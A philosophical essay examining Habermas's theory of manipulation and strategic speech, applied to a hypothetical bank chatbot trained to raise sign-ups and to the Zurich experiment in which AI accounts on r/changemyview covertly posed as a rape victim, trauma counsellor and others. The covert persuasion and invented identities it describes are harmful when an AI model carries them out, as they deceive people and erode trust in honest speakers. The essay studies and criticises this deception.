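Habermas takes four criteria from the debate about Austin (pp. 123–126). He illustrates them with the woman who announces that she has given notice at her firm and a man who warns a friend not to give notice.

1. A hearer can tell the illocutionary aim from the words. If the friend understands the warning, she knows that the man is warning her, but she has to guess from the circumstances whether he also wants to unsettle her.
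2. From the sentence "He warned her", one can work out what would make the warning an illocutionary success, namely that she understands it and accepts it. One can't work out whether it made her uneasy. If she suspects that he wishes her ill, it may only strengthen her resolve.
3. An illocutionary success has a conventional or internal connection with the speech act. Someone who accepts a command takes on an obligation to carry it out. Unease, by contrast, may or may not follow a warning.
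4. A speaker can achieve an illocutionary aim only by expressing it, but has to keep a perlocutionary aim to himself if he wants to succeed. Habermas credits this criterion to the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson.

Habermas admits that the third criterion is imprecise, because the meaning of a speech act can make some effects more likely than others. A friend who takes the warning seriously may well feel uneasy and is unlikely to feel reassured. He also excludes from the perlocutionary class many of the results that speakers want. If the friend accepts the warning and stays at her firm, she is acting on an agreement, and in 1981 he does not call this a perlocutionary effect (p. 124).

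The first three criteria concern how an effect relates to the meaning of the words, while the fourth concerns what the speaker can reveal without undermining the aim. Habermas treats the four as belonging together, but some can hold without the others. For example, a man who asks a stranger for the time may want to know whether the chemist's is still open. She cannot tell this from his question, but he would gladly explain if she asked.

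### From undeclared aims to concealed ones

Habermas supports the fourth criterion by observing that a speaker can say "I hereby promise" or "I hereby warn you", but not "I hereby frighten you" or "I hereby mislead you". He concludes that people can perform perlocutionary acts only if they do not admit their aims (p. 126).

Habermas next connects perlocutions to manipulation. A speaker with a perlocutionary aim must get the hearer to understand and accept what he says without revealing what he wants from it. The hearer thinks they are both simply trying to agree, but only she is. Habermas says this gives perlocutions the asymmetrical character of concealed strategic action (p. 127). He adds that a speaker can pursue perlocutionary aims only by deceiving the hearer into thinking he is not acting strategically (p. 128).

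The observation about verbs does not support this, because "hereby" is out of place whether or not the speaker has to hide something. "I hereby cheer you up" sounds just as odd as "I hereby mislead you", since saying that you are cheering somebody up is not enough to do it. But a friend can announce that he is going to cheer someone up and then succeed, while a car dealer who announces that he is going to mislead a customer about the mileage will probably fail.

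Habermas's own three examples fit his conclusion badly. An officer who orders an attack so that his troops will rush into a trap does have to hide his aim. But someone who proposes a bet of 3,000 dollars to embarrass another person might embarrass his victim even more by adding, "I only ask because I know you haven't got it." A host who tells a late-night story to delay his guest could say openly that he wants him to stay, and the guest might stay anyway. The host needs to hide his aim only if the guest would mind it, for example if he wants the guest to miss the last train.

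### Aims that speakers can announce

A barrister can tell the jury that she means to convince them of her client's innocence. A mother can tell her son, "I want to frighten you. Two people went through that ice last winter," and he may still be frightened and stay off the ice. Her case is especially awkward for Habermas because frightening people is the first item on his list of perlocutionary verbs. The ice really is dangerous, so the boy's fear doesn't depend on any mistake about his mother's aim.

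Roman (2016), in *Habermas, lecteur de J. L. Austin*, objects that Habermas has changed Austin's concept. For Austin, a speaker can convince someone without meaning to, and someone who persuades others on purpose may be serving a cause rather than his own interests. Habermas can answer the first point, because he sets unintended effects aside as perlocutionary only "in a trivial sense" (p. 123). But in 1981 he has no such answer to the example of the barrister, who intends her effect and says so.

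Threats can be openly strategic. A bank robber, for example, acts strategically but has to let the cashier know that he wants the money. Yet Habermas says that speakers act strategically when they want to produce perlocutionary effects (p. 129), and that they can pursue such effects only by deception. Together, these statements would rule out openly strategic speech. Habermas avoids this result by listing simple imperatives, such as the robber's "Hands up!", as a second kind of strategic speech alongside perlocutions (p. 165).

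Whether a speaker can declare an aim distinguishes open from concealed influence, but not communicative from strategic action, since both the mother and the robber can declare their aims. A definition of manipulation needs the first distinction more.

Roman also attacks the premise that a perlocutionary aim succeeds only through an illocutionary success. He imagines a teacher who shouts "Be quiet!" so that colleagues in neighbouring classrooms will think he has his class under control. The pupils ignore him, but then it starts to snow heavily and they fall silent to watch. His colleagues are impressed. Nobody obeyed the order, yet the teacher has misled people he wasn't addressing. Habermas does allow for effects on third parties (p. 129), but his model of a speaker who misuses a hearer's agreement doesn't describe this case, because the colleagues never agreed to anything.

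### Language or intentions?

According to Roman, the philosopher Erling Skjei argued in 1985 that Habermas's theory contradicts itself. Habermas says that he derives the contrast between communicative and strategic action from the structure of language. But if perlocutionary acts are acts with a hidden aim, the contrast depends on what the speaker wants. Roman illustrates the problem with a man who promises to help a woman with repairs at home. His promise is valid and he keeps it, but his hidden aim is to seduce her. The speech act alone therefore doesn't show whether he was acting strategically.

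According to Roman, Habermas agreed that the promise counts but replied that structure still matters, since the man can exploit the promise only because people expect promises to be sincere. Roman is unconvinced, because the expectation of sincerity does not show that the purpose of language itself is agreement. He thinks Habermas in fact has a theory about speakers' intentions and should admit it, although Roman would reject that theory too.

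Skjei's objection is serious for Habermas's larger project, in which language itself has to supply a standard for judging how people deal with one another. It matters much less for his account of manipulation, because most people would expect the difference between a helpful neighbour and a scheming one to lie in what each wants. Skjei proposed keeping Habermas's analysis of validity claims and dropping the contrast between communicative and strategic action. That would make the theory more consistent, but it could no longer explain what the man with the toolbox is doing wrong.

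The German philosopher Ernst Tugendhat (1985), in *Habermas on Communicative Action*, asks what Habermas means by communicative actions and what place they have among actions in general. Steinhoff (2009), in *The Philosophy of Jürgen Habermas*, argues that Habermas's definitions conflict, because the strict formula of 1981 excludes the further aims for which people coordinate their plans, such as building a house together.

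Steinhoff then argues that communicative action is just one kind of strategic action. Anyone who has an aim wants to achieve it, so even a speaker who only wants her hearer to understand and believe her is oriented towards success. He parodies Habermas's argument that agreement, unlike a cook's meal, cannot be explained without mentioning the means of reaching it. Steinhoff imagines a cook with the "illoculinary" goal that this very act of cooking should produce a certain meal. Nobody can define that goal without mentioning cooking, but cooking is still an ordinary purposive activity.

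The parody succeeds against Habermas's argument from definitions. Suppose Steinhoff is also right that everyone who speaks is acting strategically. The greengrocer who wants to sell his pears and S, who wants money for a burglary, would then both be strategic actors, but S would still have to hide his aim from H, while the greengrocer could state his openly. One could therefore give up the contrast between communicative and strategic action and still define manipulation, though one would have to describe H's mistake differently, as the belief that S has no aim she would refuse to serve.

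Habermas had reasons to want a sharper division than this. The American sociologist Jeffrey Alexander (1988), in *La nueva teoría crítica de Habermas*, a review of the 1981 book in Spanish translation, argues that the chapter on speech acts has two incompatible purposes. In criticising Weber, Habermas needs to show that nearly all action involves communication, and with it claims that people could be asked to justify. But he is also preparing to contrast everyday life with the modern economy and state, so he has to keep strategic action separate from communication.

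In 1986 Habermas replied that he had never denied that strategic actors also need to understand and interpret each other (pp. 205–206). His account of manipulation depends on their doing so, because S has to work out what kind of request H will find acceptable and then make the actual request sound like one.

### What Habermas took back in 1986

Habermas's critics persuaded him to revise the argument. In his 1986 reply he says that his nonstandard use of Austin's terms had caused misunderstandings. He now calls a speaker's success illocutionary if the hearer understands and accepts the utterance, and every further effect perlocutionary. He also admits that he was wrong to equate two distinctions (p. 202), one in the theory of meaning, about whether an effect follows from the content of what someone says, and one in the theory of action, about whether the speaker is acting strategically.

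The following cases show how an effect can fall on either side of each distinction. Only the burglary example is Habermas's, though he mentions in the same passage that a lie can convince someone just as a true statement can.

| | The speaker could declare the aim | The speaker could not declare the aim |
|---|---|---|
| The effect follows from the content | A sister asks her brother for his van, and he lends it | A dealer lies that a car has had one owner, and the buyer believes it |
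| The effect does not follow from the content | A friend tells a joke that cheers someone up | S asks H to give Y money, and Y uses it to prepare a burglary |

In 1981 Habermas in effect equated the bottom row with the right-hand column. That put the joke in the same class as the burglary. It also gave him no clear place for the dealer's lie, since the buyer believes exactly what the dealer said. In 1986 he counted only effects in the right-hand column as strategic, and concluded that one can no longer treat all perlocutions as concealed strategic actions (p. 203).

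Habermas also changed his mind about simple imperatives. In 1981 he contrasted a person who just tells someone to stop smoking with a flight attendant who gives the same instruction before landing (pp. 132–135). The flight attendant can appeal to safety regulations, which a passenger could dispute. He thought the first speaker expresses only her own will and has to rely on threats or rewards, so he classed such imperatives as strategic.

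Tugendhat tested this view with the example of a child begging from a foreigner who has just arrived in town. The foreigner seems to understand "Give me some money" as soon as he knows what he would have to do, without thinking about norms. Habermas answers that the foreigner must also have some idea why the child thinks she may ask, even if it is only that people should help those in need (p. 200). The foreigner could dispute that idea by saying that nobody should have to beg any more.

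But this answer counts against Habermas's earlier classification. If even a begging child appeals to a norm, few imperatives express only the speaker's will. Habermas concedes that Tugendhat, Skjei and Rolf Zimmermann had found contradictions in his position (p. 201). He now thinks there is a continuum between bare power and recognised authority, and treats the robber's "Hands up!" as an extreme case rather than as typical of a separate class. So if the bank's savings adviser generates the sentence "Open an account today", its imperative form does not make it strategic.

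Habermas insists that none of this affects the contrast between communicative and strategic action (p. 203). He is entitled to keep the contrast, but he has lost an argument for it. In 1981 he claimed that a speaker who aims at a perlocutionary effect must be acting strategically, so Austin's distinction led directly to his own. After 1986 he can still use Austin's terms to describe such cases, but he has to find out whether the speaker could have declared the aim before he can say whether the effect was strategic.

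### "I chose this sentence because it raises sign-ups"

The surviving test of avowability, which doesn't depend on Austin's distinction, is whether the hearer would still respond as the speaker wants if she knew his aim. It counts against the speaker if she would refuse, or would take back her answer once she knew, but not if announcing the aim in advance would merely spoil the effect, as with the surprise party and the ironic remark about the hill road.

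Suppose version B of the savings adviser generates the sentence "I am trying to convince you that the two-year account suits you best." Few customers would object, because they expect an adviser to argue for a recommendation. They can ask for the reasons and check them against another bank's offer. Convincing is a perlocutionary effect in the 1986 vocabulary, but nobody needs to hide it.

"I chose this sentence because it raises sign-ups" would probably have a different effect. Listeners do not always mind hearing that a speaker chose words for their effect, so that alone does not explain the difference. A teacher can tell her class, "I chose this example because it convinces most students," and the students will not feel cheated, because they can follow the example and see whether it proves the point. Her remark may even encourage them, since an example that has convinced many students is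 probably clear.

The difference is what the hearer relies on. If version B generates the sentence "The two-year account pays 3 per cent", the customer can look up the rate, which is the same whatever the developers rewarded. If it generates "In your position, I would take the two-year account", she has to trust that something about her position led to the recommendation. Once she learns that the sentence is there because it raises sign-ups, she has much less reason to trust it. The test can therefore give different results for two sentences in the same chat.

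Even the sentence about the rate may fail. Perhaps it raises sign-ups because customers who read about interest forget to ask about the penalty for early withdrawal. A customer who knew this might ask about the penalty and then keep her money where it is. The stated rate would still be accurate, but the sentence would no longer produce the sign-up that the developers had rewarded.

The test also depends on how one describes the speaker's aim. The bank could truthfully say that it wants to help customers find an account. S could likewise have said that he wanted Y to have some money. Speakers can nearly always find a harmless description of their aim, so the test has to use the description that would change the hearer's answer, if there is one. Habermas doesn't state this rule, but his burglary example depends on it.

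The rule does not require speakers to reveal everything a hearer might dislike. A customer might close the chat on learning that one of the developers supports a rival football club, but that, unlike the reward for sign-ups, was not one of the bank's aims and did not shape the advice.

If a salesman on commission said "I chose this sentence because it raises sign-ups," "I" would refer to him. In version B it is less clear who "I" would be, because developers rewarded earlier answers but nobody chose this one. The bank could instead say, "We trained the adviser to generate sentences that raise sign-ups." This makes little difference to the avowability test, since a customer who would have walked away from the salesman has the same reason to leave the chat.

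## Does strategic talk depend on trust in sincere talk?

Habermas also hoped that Austin's distinction would prove the parasitism thesis, that strategic uses of language depend on communicative ones (p. 122). He argued in 1981 that a speaker who wants to influence someone through words must get the hearer to understand them, so he has to use words fit for reaching an understanding (p. 126).

"Depend" could mean several things here:

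- The learning reading: people have to learn language by talking sincerely before they can use it strategically.
- The meaning reading: nobody can explain what a speech act means without mentioning the conditions under which a hearer could accept it.
- The trust reading: each act of concealed strategic action works only because somebody assumes that the speaker is sincere.

The trust reading is enough for an account of manipulation, and it is much easier to defend than the meaning reading, which Habermas needs for his larger theory.

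### Learning to talk

Habermas thinks that threats and other openly strategic speech get their meaning from an earlier habit of using language to reach understanding. His reasoning is similar to the thought that a toddler could hardly learn the word "bottle" from parents who used it at random for bottles, shoes and the cat.

Steinhoff doubts that children learn to talk in this way. A mother who holds up a bottle and says "here's the bottle" to her two-year-old is teaching the child to talk, or just enjoying herself. She is not asking the child to acknowledge that her statement is true, sincere and appropriate. Later, adults tell the child to speak properly, often in a threatening tone. Steinhoff also quotes Habermas's own concession that children first learn demands as simple imperatives backed by sanctions, and only later as appeals to norms.

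The order in which people learn sincere and strategic talk would not prove much anyway. Steinhoff points out that, by the same reasoning, all speech would be parasitic on purposive action, because nobody can talk for long without eating, and eating is a purposive activity.

The toddler does need adults who use words reliably. This requires less than communicative action, because a nanny who thinks only of her wages can teach the word just as well if she holds up a bottle when she says it.

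### What would make a request acceptable

The meaning reading depends on Habermas's theory that understanding a speech act means knowing what would make it acceptable, including the kinds of reasons a speaker could give for it. If he is right, H understands S's request for money only because she knows how someone could justify such a request. S would then be exploiting a meaning that comes from communicative action.

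Steinhoff replies that "kinds of reasons" is either too vague or too specific. He imagines a quiz in which Habermas has to guess a speech act from the clue that moral reasons and existing conventions could justify it, which is true of almost any speech act. If the theory requires more specific knowledge, the problem is that people can understand a speech act without it. Suppose a boss says to his secretary, "Please bring me a coffee." She thinks that only her employment contract could justify this, then learns in the ensuing argument that general custom does. She already understood the request before she learnt this.

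Even knowing the exact reasons a speaker would give may not be enough to tell which speech act he has performed. Someone who phones a theatre can say he would like to know whether there are tickets, ask whether there are any, or request that the clerk tell him. Steinhoff counts these as three different speech acts, although the caller would justify all of them by saying that he spoke politely and that the box office is there to provide information.

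He also finds the theory circular. A hearer has to know whether "Close the window!" is a command or a request to know which reasons could justify it, yet on Habermas's account she learns which it is by knowing those reasons. This objection seems less damaging than the case of the secretary, because a hearer can often recognize a command by the speaker's tone or uniform. But then she has identified the speech act without relying on the reasons, which is what Steinhoff thinks people do.

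Habermas could retreat to the weaker claim that someone who doesn't know a promise can be challenged as insincere hasn't fully grasped what promising is. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that strategic speech derives from communicative speech.

Steinhoff also argues that such a derivation, even if it succeeded, would not show that communicative action ranks above strategic action. A heart surgeon needs somebody to anaesthetise the patient and somebody to mop the surgeon's forehead, but this does not mean that mopping foreheads ranks above surgery. And if conversations sometimes have to begin with strategic hints, as Habermas allows, then by his own standard communicative action is also parasitic on strategic action.

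### A lantern on the harbour wall

On the trust reading, Steinhoff and Habermas disagree less than Steinhoff suggests. Habermas describes a speaker who lacks good arguments and wins his audience over while pretending to argue in good faith. Steinhoff replies that this speaker depends on the audience believing that he is arguing with them, and "Belief is not use of language." He concludes that strategic talk isn't parasitic on communicative talk. This is a fair objection to the general thesis, but in making it Steinhoff concedes that the pretence would fail if the audience believed something else.

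Steinhoff's counterexamples do not refute this point, because the speakers in them exert influence openly and the trust reading is only about concealed strategic action. A seducer can succeed with someone who sees through the game and enjoys it. An insult works without any pretence, and shouting at a man in a language he doesn't know can frighten him all the more.

The trust reading can also be true when the meaning reading is false. Suppose a gang of smugglers habitually puts a lantern on the harbour wall when it is safe to land. The boat's crew can't ask for reasons when they see the lantern, and they could know what it means without ever having thought about what would justify lighting it. One night a customs officer puts a lantern there to trick them, and the boat comes in only because the crew thinks a friend lit it.

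Put like this, the trust reading nearly follows from the definition of concealed strategic action. It is more informative about repeated deception. A single deception requires only that the crew believe the lantern is being used honestly, and that belief may be false. But after three or four raids, the crew will stay at sea even on nights when a friend is on the wall. So the officer can keep using the lantern to deceive them only if other people keep using it honestly.

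### Can purely strategic speakers tell each other anything?

The smugglers' signal resembles the cases that the American philosopher David Lewis used to explain language. On his account, a community uses a language when its members share a convention of truthfulness and trust. They try to utter only sentences that are true in the language, and they tend to believe what others tell them. They follow the convention because they have an interest in passing on information and expect others to follow it too. Amadae's *Game theory, cheap talk and post‐truth politics* explains that, on this view, truthful signalling follows from shared interests, while speakers deceive when their interests diverge and false information serves them better.

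Lewis therefore makes trust essential to language without requiring communicative action, since his speakers may tell the truth simply because it benefits them. The next question is what happens when telling the truth benefits them slightly less.

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard answer in 1982 with a model of "cheap talk", meaning messages that cost nothing to send and don't commit the sender to anything. Suppose the savings customer is deciding what share of her 8,000 euros to lock away for two years. A human adviser knows the share *x* that would suit her best, but she knows only that *x* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If she locks away the share *a*, her loss is (*a* − *x*)². The adviser earns commission and wants her to lock away ten percentage points more than suits her best, so his loss is (*a* − *x* − 0.1)². She knows the size of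 his commission.

He can't simply tell her *x*. If she followed his figure exactly, he would add ten points to it. If she then subtracted ten points, he would add twenty. But he can still say something vaguer, such as "a little" or "a lot".

Suppose he says "a little" when *x* is below some dividing point *c*, and "a lot" when it is above. She does best to choose the middle of the range he has indicated, which is *c*/2 after "a little" and (1 + *c*)/2 after "a lot". For the arrangement to be stable, the adviser must have no preference between the two messages when *x* is exactly *c*. His favourite share at that point, *c* + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between her two responses:

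*c* + 0.1 = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = ¼ + *c*/2

This gives *c* = 0.3. She locks away 15 per cent of her money (1,200 euros) when he says "a little" and 65 per cent (5,200 euros) when he says "a lot". Her average loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if he said nothing, so his advice helps her.

Three messages would not work. By the same reasoning, each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Even if the lowest range had zero width, the three widths would add up to 1.2, which is more than the available 1. With a general bias *b*, the dividing point between two messages is ½ − 2*b*. It reaches zero when the bias is 0.25, and at that bias or any larger one, she can learn nothing from what the adviser says.

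The model bears on an argument by the Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath. According to a Metapsychology review of his book *Communicative Action and Rational Choice*, Heath supports Habermas's claim that communication requires a second type of action, and argues that game-theoretic accounts of communication break down as soon as the speakers' interests conflict. "As soon as" is too strong, since the adviser in the model still tells the customer something useful despite their conflicting interests. But he tells her much less than people manage to communicate in practice. Many salesmen on commission would tell her the right share, because they think it is wrong to mislead a customer.

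Heath (2001) can accommodate these salesmen. He drops Habermas's argument from speech acts and adds norm-governed action to rational choice theory as a separate type of action. *Can Strategic Reasoning Alone Account for the Formation of Social Norms?*, a 2010 discussion of the book, reports that Heath finds Habermas's criticism of instrumental reason not critical enough. One can therefore agree with Habermas and Amadae that strategic reasoning fails to explain ordinary conversation, while rejecting Habermas's reasons.

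The model shows that a message can carry information between two people who each pursue only their own success. But it doesn't explain why the English phrases have the meanings they do, or why the customer listens at all, so it doesn't settle whether words can have meaning without communicative action. The result would be just as stable if the adviser said "a lot" for low shares and "a little" for high ones, and the customer knew it. It would be just as stable if she ignored everything he said.

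The model presupposes earlier truthfulness and trust, because the adviser and the customer already share a language. This does not support Habermas's theory of meaning. A follower of Habermas might conclude that the shared language comes from communicative action, but Lewis's conventions would also explain it, and they require only that people have had enough interests in common to make truthful talk a habit.

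### What suspicion costs

The customer in the model knows that the adviser is biased, like a customer who has read version C's notice. Suppose instead that she believes he has no bias, as version B's customers do, and follows whatever figure he gives. He then adds ten points each time, or as many as there is room for, and her average loss is about 0.009, less than a third of what she loses when she knows about the commission.

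She is worse off knowing the truth about the adviser because his lie is small and he can give detailed advice when she trusts him. Once she is suspicious, the advice is reduced to two vague phrases. This does not excuse the adviser, who got her to lock away money on a false understanding of what he was doing. She would also lose far more if his hidden bias were larger.

By the same calculation, if the customer wrongly thinks that an honest, unbiased adviser has a bias of 0.25 or more, she will ignore him, and her loss will rise from zero to 0.083. Concealed persuasion uses up trust that other people's honesty produced, and once people discover it, some of the harm may fall on those who were honest.

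### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, the forum that Dönmez and Falenska studied. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the design. They assigned each post at random to one of three conditions:

- Generic: the models received only the post.
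- Personalisation: the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments.
- Community aligned: a model trained on comments that had earned a delta wrote the reply.

For every post, the system generated 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge picked a winner in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account then posted the winner after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes. The system thus selected replies almost purely for their persuasive effect, although the judge only predicted which reply would persuade.

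| Condition | Share of comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2–3% |

The gap between machines and people is large, and the researchers found that the speed of the AI replies did not explain it. Personal information made hardly any difference. But the figures cover 478 of 1,061 posts, because the researchers excluded those that had since disappeared. The Decoder reports totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about one delta per 13 comments, still well above the human rate. The accounts also never admitted to being AI in any condition of the experiment, so it cannot show how much of the effect depended on concealment.

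Some of the comments plainly depended on trust in sincere talk. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments. In 43 per cent, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma, and 65 per cent appealed to personal experience. Human commenters on the forum also mostly appeal to experience when they claim authority, so the accounts were imitating the kind of evidence people there offer.

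The invented lives are the clearest case of manipulation in Habermas's sense, because a reader who gave weight to a survivor's testimony would stop doing so on learning that there was no survivor. The wish to change people's minds was not concealed, since the forum was devoted to it, and a generic argument about teachers' pay might have convinced even a poster who knew where it came from. The researchers told the moderators that they had reviewed every comment by hand, so people knew about the deception whether or not a language model can know that it is deceiving someone.

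The researchers also said that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. In saying so, they came close to admitting that the plan would have failed if the posters had known about it, though the forum's rule against AI-generated comments would have stopped an open study anyway.

No user said they suspected that AI had written the comments, according to the abstract. The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told everyone else on 26 April. The moderators filed a complaint with the university, which had approved the study and then formally warned the lead researcher. Reddit suspended the accounts, and 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the company's chief lawyer considered legal action. The researchers then decided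 not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

The university's ethics commission had called the risks minimal, thinking of harm to individuals, such as trauma. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. One reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article expected to become "unpersuadable" if bot accounts were common. Another could not see why it mattered who wrote the words if they had an effect. That view may be reasonable for an argument about teachers' pay, which anyone can check, but a woman who really was raped and writes about it on the forum now faces readers who wonder whether she exists.

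### Does suspicion spread to sincere speakers?

People lower their opinion of a source that has misled them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of manipulative tactics in language models, had participants rate AI advice before and after a debriefing. In the control group of 250 people, the mean accuracy rating fell by about one point, to 3.9, and mean intended reliance fell by 0.6, to 3.6. But these ratings concern the advice itself, while Gilbert's worry was about everyone else on the forum.

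*PeerPen* (2026) reports interviews about an AI writing tool for people who support each other online through mental health problems. One participant thought that if the public knew about such tools, readers would begin to doubt whether a person had written any given comment. The researchers call this an authorship spillover effect. So far this is a prediction by a few interviewees.

Book reviews show that readers already suspect AI authorship without a label or disclosure to prompt them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 reviews with one to three stars, covering 78 Amazon bestsellers. Only 4.4 per cent raised the suspicion that AI had written the book, but this rose to 35 per cent for books about generative AI, and even for gardening books it was 5.7 per cent. Some reviewers had evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as a general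 complaint about formulaic writing, which a human author has no easy way to rebut. Dibia could not establish which books AI had written, so the study doesn't show how often readers were wrong.

The best experimental evidence points the other way. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had people play economic games for money, with ChatGPT sometimes deciding on another participant's behalf. In a game about trusting a partner with money, 74 per cent trusted a human but only 62 per cent trusted ChatGPT. When participants didn't know whether they were dealing with a human or ChatGPT, they behaved no worse across the games than they did towards a known human, even though they expected many others to let ChatGPT decide for them.

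People can also trust a partner they know is a machine. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a single chat before a repeated cooperation game raised people's cooperation with an AI partner from 49 to 84 per cent. When they could chat, people cooperated with the AI no less than with a human.

These results fit the cheap-talk model quite well. In that model, the customer's willingness to listen depends on what she thinks the adviser wants, whether or not he is a person. ChatGPT was not trying to persuade anyone in the games, so participants had no particular reason to be wary of a partner that might be a machine. People on r/changemyview have a much better reason to be wary, because they now know that somebody invented survivors to change their minds.

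A covert AI can also win trust of its own. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, participants chatted with a human and with an AI they thought was human, and came to trust the AI more. In a sense the AI produced that trust by being attentive. But the participants were trusting a person they believed they had met, and they could believe this because friendly chat usually does come from a real person.

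Deltas are public, so researchers could test this more directly by checking whether human comments that rely on personal experience earned fewer of them after 26 April 2025 than before. Since suspicion of AI has grown everywhere since then, they would have to compare these comments with human comments on the same forum that rely on argument alone. If deltas fell only for the personal stories, the experiment would have made it harder for people who told such stories truthfully to persuade others.

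## Can a language model make a sincerity claim and redeem it?

The readers on r/changemyview who gave weight to an invented survivor's story assumed somebody meant it. The bank's customer assumes something similar when the savings adviser generates the sentence "I really think this account suits you." She can't look up whether the adviser really thinks so, the way she can look up the interest rate.

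If she doubts the rate a human adviser quotes or his right to recommend anything, she can ask him for reasons. If she doubts his sincerity, his assurances won't help, and she has to watch what he does, as the student who fetched the professor's water had to. It would count strongly in his favor if he had put his own mother's savings into the account, and against him if she overheard him recommend it just as warmly to a man with different needs. Such evidence builds up slowly and is never conclusive.

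Three questions about a language model need separate answers: whether it raises a sincerity claim, whether it has a state that could make the claim true, and whether it can answer for the claim if it is false. They are separate because a speaker can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A swindler who tells a widow he loves her raises the claim and has to answer for it, but he does not love her. A man who says "I love you" in his sleep may well love his wife, but he has claimed nothing. A three-year-old who says sorry may mean it, but nobody will hold him to it later.

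Monti rejects all of this for chatbots because he thinks they have no inner states that their conduct could confirm. In his view, any emotion or preference they express is therefore only text that their designers made to sound human. But the swindler has no love to express either, and he still raises a sincerity claim. Even if Monti is right about inner states, the other two questions remain open.

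### Does the sentence claim anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's output can have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. On this view, the adviser's sentence is like marks left by waves in the sand that happen to look like writing.

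Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that chatbots may well lack such intentions but deny that meaning requires them, even in people. They imagine a doctor who means to remind his child of a test at 4pm but sends the text to a nurse by mistake. The nurse tests a patient at four and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. Likewise, someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" has said something false. They hold that words get their meaning from conventions and from a causal history linking each use to earlier ones. A model trained on people's text acquires words with that history. They compare it to a chess program, whose output counts as moves even though the program does not intend to follow the rules.

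If Stone and Stojnić are right, critics can call a chatbot's first-person sentences untrue. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays for a literary agent, and it called one of them "a stunning piece" without having retrieved it. Stone and Stojnić point out that "stunning" normally expresses the speaker's own taste and requires acquaintance with the work. By the same reasoning, "I really think this account suits you" is untrue if the adviser does not think so.

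A sentence can be meaningful without anyone vouching for it. A birthday card printed with "I'm so proud of you" is meaningful on the shop shelf, but nobody vouches for the message until a customer signs the card and gives it to someone. Stone and Stojnić deliberately leave open whether a chatbot itself means or asserts anything.

Philosophers have discussed this question mostly for assertion. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to think chatbots can assert things. Developers tune them to be informative. Chatbots seem to distinguish stating facts from telling stories or asking questions, and they defend, explain and retract what they have stated, much as people do. Williams and Bayne also list doubts about whether chatbots understand their sentences, have beliefs and intentions, keep track of what their hearers think, or are subject to the norms of assertion.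 They conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters", like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what he did today.

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set a stricter standard, requiring that a system's outputs have the function of describing things and that the people it deals with can sanction it. Models tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement but, in their view, not the second. As Williams and Bayne report the argument, people must be able to keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people have pressed a button to complain. It responds to its poor reputation, but that reputation isn't bad for it. Reto Gubelmann also denies that chatbots can assert, because they lack intentions and have no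 interests of their own. Neri Marsili suggests that artificial utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people's intuitions conflict.

Treating assertion as a matter of degree works well to describe what a toddler can do. It helps the customer less, because she wants to know whether anyone guarantees the advice, and it is hard to see what half a guarantee would be. The philosophers Mitchell Green and Jan Michel similarly doubt that anything can be partly a promise or partly a bet.

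The debate also leaves open whether a model can be sincere, because people can assert things insincerely. Bernard Williams, whom Williams and Bayne quote, tied assertion to deciding whether what one says will match what one believes. If he is right, a speaker that could never be insincere could not assert anything in the full sense.

Manipulation in Habermas's sense doesn't depend on whether the model has made a sincerity claim. It requires the hearer to believe the exchange is sincere, and the customer can believe this either way. If the model has made no such claim, the bank has let her think she was given a guarantee of sincerity when nobody gave one.

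### What "I really think" could be true of

To think that an account suits a customer, a human adviser needs to have taken in the relevant facts about her, such as her debts and when she will want the money, and to have reached a view that he would give up if those facts were different. He doesn't need a warm feeling. Monti's denial that chatbots have inner states is therefore less convincing when applied to "I think" than to "I'm delighted".

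There is some evidence that language models have states that resemble beliefs. Williams and Bayne describe an experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a direction in the internal activity of two models from the LLaMA family that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along this direction made the models treat false statements as true, and shifting it the other way made them treat true statements as false. This makes it hard to maintain that models could have nothing resembling a belief, though it does not show that a model forms a view on anything as complicated as what suits a particular saver.

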